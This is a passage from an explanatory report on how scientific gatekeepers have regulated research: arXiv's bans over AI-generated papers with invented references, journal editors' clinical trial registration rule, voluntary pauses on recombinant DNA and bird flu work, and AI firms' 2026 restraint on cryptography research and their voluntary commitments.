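The second part of the penalty, the peer-review requirement, worried some authors more than the first. A preprint is useful because it comes out before peer review, so a blogger at Economist Writing Every Day called it essentially a lifetime ban on posting preprints. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, replied that the extra consequences were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly submitting very bad papers. In July, he told CERN Courier that arXiv would require peer review only "in a number of cases",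 depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the restriction after three accepted papers. This is far more proportionate than the rule Dietterich announced, but authors shouldn't have to learn the length of a penalty from an interview.

The procedure has safeguards. TechCrunch reported that a moderator must flag the violation and a section chair must confirm the evidence. Authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, according to TechSpot. The appeal process is less clear. arXiv's general guidance, *Appealing a moderation decision*, covers papers that arXiv has declined or reclassified. Most of those appeals take up to two weeks, and arXiv gives no detailed feedback on the result. That may be acceptable for a dispute over one paper, but arXiv should explain its decision to someone facing a year's ban.

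Co-authors are at risk too, because arXiv holds everyone on a paper responsible for all of it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked what would happen if a stranger added his name to an AI-generated paper. Sigurðsson later said that only people who consented to be listed share responsibility. He said that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the relevant institutions. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posted an offending paper without clearance, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish that person instead of suspending everyone.

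Another critic, Justin Angel, predicted that arXiv would not enforce the rule against well-known researchers at prestigious institutions. Dietterich accepted that the detection algorithm and the moderators could both be biased, and invited researchers to study them. Even if every ban rested on solid evidence, bias in choosing which papers to examine would let some guilty authors avoid a ban.

### Can arXiv police the rule at scale?

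The number of potential cases is very large. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin et al., 2026), co-written by arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other repositories. It conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argued in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that if authors post thousands of such papers on arXiv every year, its staff must either take on the onerous work of judging every case and handling appeals, or punish only some authors. But if most offenders expect to escape punishment, they have little reason to start checking their references.

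ICLR's experience supports him. ICLR needed at least three people to check each flagged paper, and it had a large committee for about 19,500 submissions a year. arXiv received more than twice as many in October 2026 alone. Its nearly 300 volunteer moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day that month, with almost 4,000 waiting, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report from *Nature*.

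Selective enforcement could still work if a few people cause most of the trouble, because arXiv could exclude them without having to deter everyone else. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* that he had informal evidence of this pattern. Dietterich has also said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. But Yin and his co-authors found that invented references were spread thinly over many papers and were especially common among small teams of early-career researchers. Bans may therefore work better against people who mass-produce papers than against ordinary authors who are careless with citations.

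Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban for roughly this reason. She saw it as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, and said research had many rules but few ways to enforce them. Some critics wanted tougher penalties. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, a commentator named Vainker called a one-year publication ban for citing invented work "an absolute minimum".

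No public count of arXiv's bans appears to exist. Sigurðsson said in October that arXiv had banned a batch of authors in May over invented references, but the report gave no number. Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether Richardson was right, and authors can't judge how likely they are to face a ban. arXiv could publish anonymous totals, as ACM does.

Submissions have kept rising since the ban. Gault (2026) reported in 404 Media that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about double the number two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, but it still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Moderators have therefore had no relief, though the figures don't show that the ban failed,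 because it targets unchecked AI output and an author can easily write a weak paper with real references. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns submitting.

Banned authors can also post their work elsewhere, as Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI tools for peer review, objected in *Nature*. Dietterich replied that platforms need to work together, and that arXiv is not obliged to host irresponsible work just because another site will. His reply is a good defence of arXiv's right to refuse papers, but a ban on only one platform does little to keep bad papers out of the literature.

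### Why these gatekeepers could act

The cases had three things in common. The organisers published a rule before punishing anyone under it, and at ICML each reviewer had agreed to the relevant policy. They looked for evidence that the accused would find hard to dispute. They could also impose the penalty themselves, by refusing a paper or closing an account, without waiting for a university to investigate or a publisher to cooperate.

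The second condition was the hardest to meet, and it shaped what the organisers chose to punish. ICML acted only under its total ban, where any proven use was a violation. arXiv punished authors for obvious failures to check AI text, which avoided the question of how much AI text was too much. ICLR first required everyone to disclose AI use, but its clearest penalties were for references that did not exist. The NeurIPS position paper track went furthest in trying to measure how much of a paper AI had written, and its evidence was the most open to dispute.

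This approach protects innocent people fairly well but rarely punishes careful violators. A reviewer who rewrites a chatbot's assessment in their own words, or an author who checks every reference and hides that a model wrote the paper, leaves little evidence that these organisations could safely use.

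## How did journal editors make clinical trial registration the norm?

In September 2004, the editors of eleven medical journals jointly announced that they would consider a clinical trial for publication only if its researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they began enrolling patients. The machine-learning conferences and arXiv, by contrast, each acted alone, so an author they turned away could often go elsewhere. Within months of the editors' announcement, researchers in many countries started registering their trials, before any new law required it. This is probably the strongest case for self-regulation by editors, although they were much better at getting researchers to register trials than to report the results faithfully.

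### How trials disappear

A clinical trial assigns people to different treatments and compares the results. Doctors usually judge a drug on a whole body of trials, so a missing trial can mislead them even if every published one is accurate. In ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, the statement that announced the rule, the editors admitted that they and researchers were most enthusiastic about trials that showed a large benefit, less excited about trials in which a new treatment did worse than the standard one, and least interested in inconclusive trials. They also said that results that threatened someone's financial interests were particularly likely to stay hidden.

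Researchers can also report a trial selectively. Before it starts, they choose a primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within 30 days. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they then present that outcome as the primary one, readers will think the drug worked.

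A dated public entry lets outsiders search for registered trials that never led to a paper. They can also compare the outcome reported in a paper with the one the researchers originally planned.

Timing is crucial because companies must register a trial before it starts, when nobody knows how it will turn out. A company that might want to publish a success in a leading journal has to register, and if the trial then fails, the entry still shows that it took place. If companies could wait for the result before registering, the threat to refuse a paper would probably do little to stop them from hiding a failed trial, since they wouldn't need a journal for that.

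### The rule and its deadlines

The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005. Earlier trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. Without this later deadline, the editors would have had to exempt ongoing trials or reject them for breaking a rule that didn't exist when they began. The rule did not cover early studies of toxicity or of how the body processes a drug.

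The editors relied on registries run by others. They accepted any that was free to search, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, run by a non-profit body and able to check its data. As far as they knew, only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified. The US National Library of Medicine had opened it in 2000 to carry out a 1997 law that required registration of some trials for serious or life-threatening conditions.

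In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, May 2005), the editors complained that some drug companies were filling in the forms without revealing much, entering "investigational drug" where the law required the name of the treatment. The editors said they would treat such entries as inadequate. They also adopted a list of 20 required items drawn up at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, including the primary outcome and when researchers would measure it.

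### The surge of 2005

In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) of the National Library of Medicine found that the registry grew by 73% in less than five months, with a spike in the weeks around the 13 September deadline.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials of treatments, from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
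| Trials of treatments, from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials of treatments, from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |

The entries also became more informative. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 drug and vaccine trials were listed with a vague phrase instead of the drug's name. By October, only one of 184 was. The law already required companies to fill in that field, but the registry's staff had limited power to insist on a specific name.

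Companies were less forthcoming about outcomes. They left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the trials they registered during this period, when the registry did not require it. Zarin and colleagues examined 657 entries in which the ten largest drug companies did name an outcome, and found that only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time for measuring it. An entry such as "clinical response" makes a later change of outcome almost impossible to detect, because nearly any result would fit it.

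### Lawsuits, the WHO and Congress

Others besides the editors were also pushing for registration in 2004. GlaxoSmithKline faced lawsuits in the United States and Britain over its antidepressant Paxil, and the public was worried about undisclosed safety problems with Paxil and with Merck's painkiller Vioxx. The American drug industry's trade association had already announced a trials database, planned for launch that October, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004). Members of Congress introduced bills in 2005 to make registration compulsory for more trials.

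These pressures probably made companies more willing to cooperate, but they don't explain the pattern of registrations very well. Registrations spiked around the editors' deadline, which no court or legislature had set. More than half of the additional trials of treatments came from universities, foundations and similar bodies, which had little to fear from lawsuits against drug companies. Of the trials that companies added, 45% fell outside the 1997 law, which covered only trials involving a certain kind of application to the US drug regulator.

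The WHO's contribution is harder to separate from the editors'. In April 2004, the WHO began assigning a standard number to every randomised trial that its own ethics board approved. *Registering transparency*, a history of the WHO's registry work, traces the decision to build an international platform to the Paxil lawsuits and the editors' statement. The editors were therefore partly responsible for the platform, and the WHO then helped them by providing common standards and more registries. From June 2007, ICMJE accepted registration in any of the WHO's primary registries.

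The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act came too late to explain the early growth in registration. ClinicalTrials.gov already held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries by May 2007, according to *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007), and Congress passed the act later that year. The act legally required registration for many more trials and also required sponsors to report results, for which the registry added a database in 2008. Since then, nobody has been able to say precisely how much of the improvement is due to editors and how much to the law, research funders or ethics boards.

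### Who complied later

Zarin and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate for 2005 because nobody knew how many trials existed, so the surge in registrations does not show that most researchers complied.

Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, started from published papers instead. They took 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that leading general and specialist journals had published, all indexed in 2008, and looked for each one in the registries:

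| Registration | Trials |
|---|---|
| Registered before the trial ended, with a clear primary outcome | 147 (45.5%) |
| Not registered | 89 (27.6%) |
| Registered after the trial ended | 45 (13.9%) |
| Registered with a missing or unclear primary outcome | 39 (12.1%) |
| Registered after the trial ended, with an unclear primary outcome | 3 (0.9%) |

The 45.5% figure overstates compliance with the editors' rule, because it includes trials registered after they started, which the rule forbade. Among the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues could determine which results the discrepancy favoured in 23 of these 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured statistically significant ones. The sample included many journals outside ICMJE, and general journals had a better record than specialist ones, according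 to Medical Xpress' *Some discrepancies exist between outcomes indicated in trial registration and later publications* (2009).

Registration has improved since then. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the share of trials registered before they started rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. More recent studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology trials and 69% in Swiss trials. These samples differ too much to give a reliable trend, but even in the Swiss sample, which had the highest rate, nearly a third of trials broke a rule that is two decades old.

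Outcome switching has not clearly declined. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials (33%), about the same share as Mathieu and colleagues had found ten years earlier. *Discrepancy review* cites pooled estimates of 29% to 37%, based on more than 6,000 publications.

Authors hardly ever tell readers about these changes. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues compared registry histories with papers for 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 161 of them (55%), the researchers had changed a primary outcome. Many of the changes were minor, such as a new time of measurement, but 67 trials had a major one, such as dropping a primary outcome. Only two of the 161 papers mentioned a change.

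### What happens to rejected trials

*The BMJ* enforces the registration rule. Loder (2017), in *The persistent problem of unregistered clinical trials*, counted 104 trials that the journal had rejected since spring 2013 because their researchers had registered them late or not at all.

Blanco and colleagues followed what happened to 176 improperly registered trials submitted to *The BMJ* from 2019 to 2021. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days, and had not registered 23 at all. The other seven were in registries that ICMJE doesn't accept. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials (88%), usually about a year after submission. *The BMJ* itself published one, after accepting the authors' explanation that a wrong email address had delayed their registration by a few days.

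Of the 155 published trials, 96 (62%) were in journals that claimed to follow ICMJE's Recommendations, according to a list that ICMJE has since discontinued. Only 24 papers acknowledged the registration problem. The study shows that one journal's refusal mostly delays a paper. It doesn't show how common late registration is, because it started from trials that *The BMJ*'s editors had flagged.

Rejecting papers on trials that were not registered in time also has a drawback, as Habibzadeh (2011) pointed out in *Clinical trial registration*. The rule is meant to make every trial public, but an editor who enforces it refuses to publish the results of a completed one. The editors' best defence is that the threat of rejection makes other researchers register in time. That defence weakens each time a journal that claims to follow the rule publishes a trial that broke it.

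### Journals that would not correct papers

The COMPare project tested whether leading journals would correct outcome switching once someone pointed it out. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan that the researchers had made before the trial began. If the paper had left out a planned outcome or added a new one without declaring the change, they sent the journal a short letter for publication.

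They found enough discrepancies to send letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). Many concerned secondary outcomes, which matter less, but 13 trials had left out a planned primary outcome completely. The journals published 23 of the letters:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
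| *The BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. *The BMJ* posted its two letters only as online comments, but it formally corrected one trial.

The editors at *Annals* argued that early registry entries are often vague or out of date and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Pre-specification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship". Some changes do improve a trial, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because CONSORT, a reporting guideline that all five journals were listed as endorsing, allows changes as long as the paper declares and explains them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who oversee the registries.

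Editors of four of these journals, all except *The BMJ*, had signed the 2004 statement. They had created a public record that let readers see when a trial's outcomes had been changed, but two of their journals rejected every letter from people who used it.

### Why registration was easier to enforce

An editor can check in seconds whether a manuscript has a registry number. Checking whether the researchers registered on time takes longer, because the editor has to compare the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. Authors can be mistaken or lie about whether they registered on time. When *The BMJ* asked researchers whose trials were registered late whether they had registered in advance, 60 of the 72 who answered said they had. Some researchers have changed the start date in the registry to make a late registration look timely.

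Checking outcomes takes much more work. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial. Researchers can also update their registry entries, so an editor who compares the paper only with the latest entry can miss a change. In 14% of the trials Holst and colleagues checked, the paper matched the latest entry but an earlier version showed a different primary outcome.

Researchers seem to comply more with registration requirements that are easier to check. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, a 2026 study of 45 trials, found that every registry number in the papers was correct, but the primary outcomes differed from the final registry entry in eight trials and the secondary outcomes differed in 30.

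Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Goldacre and colleagues did the checking for free and the journals still rejected most of their letters. In a randomised study at 13 journals, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) gave peer reviewers the registered outcomes of the trials they were reviewing (*Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*). Published outcomes did not match registered ones more often as a result, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

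Editors' incentives probably also matter. Rejecting an unregistered trial mainly hurts its authors, but correcting a published one draws attention to the journal's own mistake. Editors who were willing to enforce the rule against authors therefore had much less reason to correct published trials.

Language models may soon make it cheap to check trials for changed outcomes. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, used language models to compare the outcomes in early and final registry entries for 150 trials. The system found 97% of the changed outcomes, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, with models that are now well behind the best. It has not yet been tested on journal articles, where outcomes are scattered across text and tables. It also can't determine whether a change was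 justified, and editors would still have to be willing to act on the results.

### What the editors had in their favour

Blanco and colleagues attribute the rule's effect to the threat of losing access to influential journals, which can damage a researcher's career. Complying also took researchers fairly little work. Companies worried that registration would reveal their plans to competitors, but it did not stop them from running their trials.

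Acting together made the editors' threat to reject unregistered trials much stronger. It also protected the editors, because all eleven journals were bound by the same dates and none risked losing good papers to another. What later happened to the trials *The BMJ* rejected shows how the threat weakens when other journals claim to follow a rule but don't enforce it.

The editors also had ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that the US government had already built and paid for. The National Library of Medicine, which ran it, was a member of ICMJE. Because the registry was open, outsiders such as Mathieu and Goldacre could measure how well researchers and journals were doing. The editors made the rule themselves, but their success depended partly on the state from the beginning.

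Journal editors could refuse to publish a paper, but they could not make a company write up a trial it did not want to report. The 2007 law addressed this by requiring companies to post results. It was looser than the editors' rule in one respect, because it let sponsors register up to 21 days after the first patient enrolled. An American researcher can therefore obey the law and still register too late for a journal that enforces the editors' rule.

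## Have scientists restrained their own research when it looked dangerous?

Scientists have sometimes paused or restricted their own research because it looked dangerous. The pauses were mostly short, though, and the restrictions that lasted came from governments and funders.

Most journal and conference rules cover how researchers report work they have already done. Even the rule on registering trials in advance leaves companies free to run them. Researchers sacrifice much more when they give up an experiment or withhold the details needed to repeat one, because a rival who does neither may get the discovery and the credit.

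### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combination, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, biochemists did much of this work and had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. Scientists who discussed the experiments in 1973 worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

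In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in three leading journals. They asked researchers to put off two kinds of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they also urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it.

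The signatories belonged to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which could not punish anyone. Their main advantage was credibility, because they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, and because the pause they requested would delay their own work. No clear breach seems to have come to light, but nobody was inspecting laboratories.

The pause lasted seven months and ended with a conference at Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

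A researcher would first estimate how dangerous an experiment might be, mainly from the DNA's source, and then choose safeguards to match. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still opposed any attempt at the few experiments they considered most dangerous. *Trust in Science* describes the outcome as a refinement and partial lifting of the 1974 ban.

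A graded rule is easier to accept than a ban because most people can carry on working. It can also change with the evidence. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed its requirements from the late 1970s as the feared accidents failed to happen. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the pause as an overreaction. But nobody knew in 1974 how the experiments would turn out, and a seven-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice for finding out more.

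In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar conference. Because the NIH paid for much of American biology, a laboratory that ignored them risked its funding. Compliance still depended heavily on researchers' honesty. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene with material that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with certified material, and the episode became public only months later. The guidelines did not apply to companies that used their own money, although many said they would follow them.

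### Who was missing from Asilomar

The organisers focused the agenda on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the conference considered under what conditions research should proceed, not whether it should, and some scientists who did not attend disagreed with that aim.

*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) examines three notable absences from the Asilomar meeting. The most important absentee was probably Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained how someone might misuse recombinant DNA. Cobb questions how representative the meeting was, given these absences.

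The public had no say in the pause. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose it and to lift it. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them, and in 1977 it passed its own ordinance. The council treated the work as a public health issue in a crowded city, which the scientists at Asilomar had hardly considered.

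The narrow agenda made agreement easier, and so did the lack of money at stake. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the new techniques had no practical application yet, though the organisers expected some. Few people at the conference therefore had a product to protect. That changed quickly: Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH had issued its guidelines.

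### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. Both teams wanted to know whether it could become a pandemic strain. The NIH had helped fund both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

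In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had never made such a recommendation before and had no power to enforce it. The editors were willing to consider it if the government found a way to share the details with scientists who needed them, for example to monitor outbreaks. Officials had not produced a workable system by the time the board reconsidered.

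In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. In February, participants at a WHO meeting where flu specialists were heavily represented favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts, heard new information, some of it in a closed briefing, and reversed its advice. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to favour publication.

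The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to an American journal. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the attempt to withhold the details delayed publication by about six months.

Supporters of publication argued that health officials could use the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents replied that nobody can take back a published method. Both arguments came too late to have much effect, because the work was finished, Fouchier had already described it at a conference, and reviewers and officials in several countries had read the manuscripts.

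The pause on new experiments was more successful. It lasted a year, six times as long as the researchers had promised, and they ended it in January 2013, saying that several governments had set conditions for the work. They had also been under pressure to show that they could control themselves before governments imposed controls on them.

The government controls that followed mostly applied to research before it began. In March 2012, a US policy required federal agencies to review the work they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In 2013, the health department added a special review for proposals similar to Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review by senior officials.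 Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, these controls worked through funding and did little to restrict privately financed research.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers tried to regulate themselves in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Authors had to discuss how their work might benefit or harm society, or state that they foresaw no consequences.

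Organisers did not reject papers for weak statements. They could reject a paper on ethical grounds, but usually only months after the research was finished. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions. The programme chairs reported that 13 technically strong papers went to ethics reviewers and that the chairs rejected four of them for ethical reasons.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of the NeurIPS statements closely. The statements covered concerns such as bias, privacy and lost jobs, but varied widely in how specific they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that NeurIPS had needed better incentives and clearer guidance. Neither study could show whether writing a statement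 had led anyone to change or abandon a project, which would be the best evidence of restraint.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that covered reproducibility as well as ethics. One question asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer no if they explained why. A checklist is quicker to fill in and easier for reviewers to use. It also requires less thought about harm, though many of the 2020 statements had not shown much either.

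### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

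The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

Withholding the methods is close to normal practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix. Replacing cryptography across the internet, however, takes years, and no single company can do it. That makes the case for secrecy stronger than it is for an ordinary software flaw, but the secrecy may also have to last much longer.

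Some of this restraint came at the government's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, in private talks that began in the summer. The government then asked them to pause this work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that all three had paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's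 chief research officer, had given his staff a similar instruction.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention any pause. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued for stress-testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). The companies chose to report what they had found, but they seem to have stopped looking for more mainly because the government asked them to.

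The NSA may go further. According to Geo News, it has proposed security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a first look at any significant findings. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. This is a good argument against expecting secrecy to last, especially since two American companies had already found weaknesses separately within months. It is less convincing against a short delay that gives banks and governments time to replace their encryption. A pause on research, however, also stops the companies from finding out which other algorithms are weak.

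### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic had handled another discovery very differently days earlier. Its models had found results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the company showed these results privately to several cryptographers in November and then published them. A new panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the resulting attack would need more computation than known ones and did not break any deployed standard in practice. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, also assessed the results and said it remained confident in the standards.

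Nobody outside a small circle can do the same for the undisclosed weaknesses. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three US agencies responsible for cybersecurity policy and defence, said on 2 December that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they had reached that view in consultation with the companies. British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists, according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). This makes it unlikely that the claim was invented or exaggerated, but independent cryptographers still cannot judge how serious the problem is.

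The secrecy also caused an immediate problem. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of detail fed speculation that widely used encryption had been broken. The companies could reduce such speculation by letting a few independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and publish a conclusion without the method, much as the review group did for the lattice results.

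| Restraint | Who decided | Who knew the details | Who could check | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven scientists | Anyone who read their letter | Nobody had the job | Seven months |
| Withholding of bird flu methods, 2011 | Journals, on a government board's advice | Authors, reviewers and officials | People with the full manuscripts | About six months |
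| Pause on bird flu experiments, 2012 | 39 researchers | Anyone who read their letter | Nobody had the job, though funders could ask | One year |
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | Conference organisers | Any reader of the papers | Reviewers and readers | One conference |
| Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | The companies, in consultation with the US government | The companies and some officials | Officials with access | Continuing |
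| Pause on AI cryptography research, 2026 | The companies, at the NSA's request | The companies and the NSA | Probably only the NSA | Since October at Anthropic |

The bird flu papers are the closest precedent for the cryptographic weaknesses, because in both cases people tried to contain a result that already existed. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and they had to go through journals, where editors and officials could at least debate the papers. An AI company does not need a journal and may have commercial reasons to keep a powerful method secret, so it can stay silent for much longer, until a competitor finds the same method.

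The earlier pauses also came with a plan for ending them. Berg and his colleagues called for an international meeting to reconsider theirs, and the flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended. Neither the NSA nor the companies appear to have said publicly when AI research on cryptography can resume, or who will decide.

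## What have frontier AI developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have promised to test their models, protect them from theft, report on their risks, hold back any they cannot make safe, and let outsiders audit their controls. They have a fairly good record on promises they can keep by publishing a document. There is much less public evidence about what they do internally, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened some of their strictest rules.

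### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (this is called red-teaming)
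2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against outside thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests
7. research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
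8. support work on major problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public learn about AI.

The first version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until laws covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later revoked, but the commitments remained in place.

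### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the companies' own wording. For each indicator, a company got one point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

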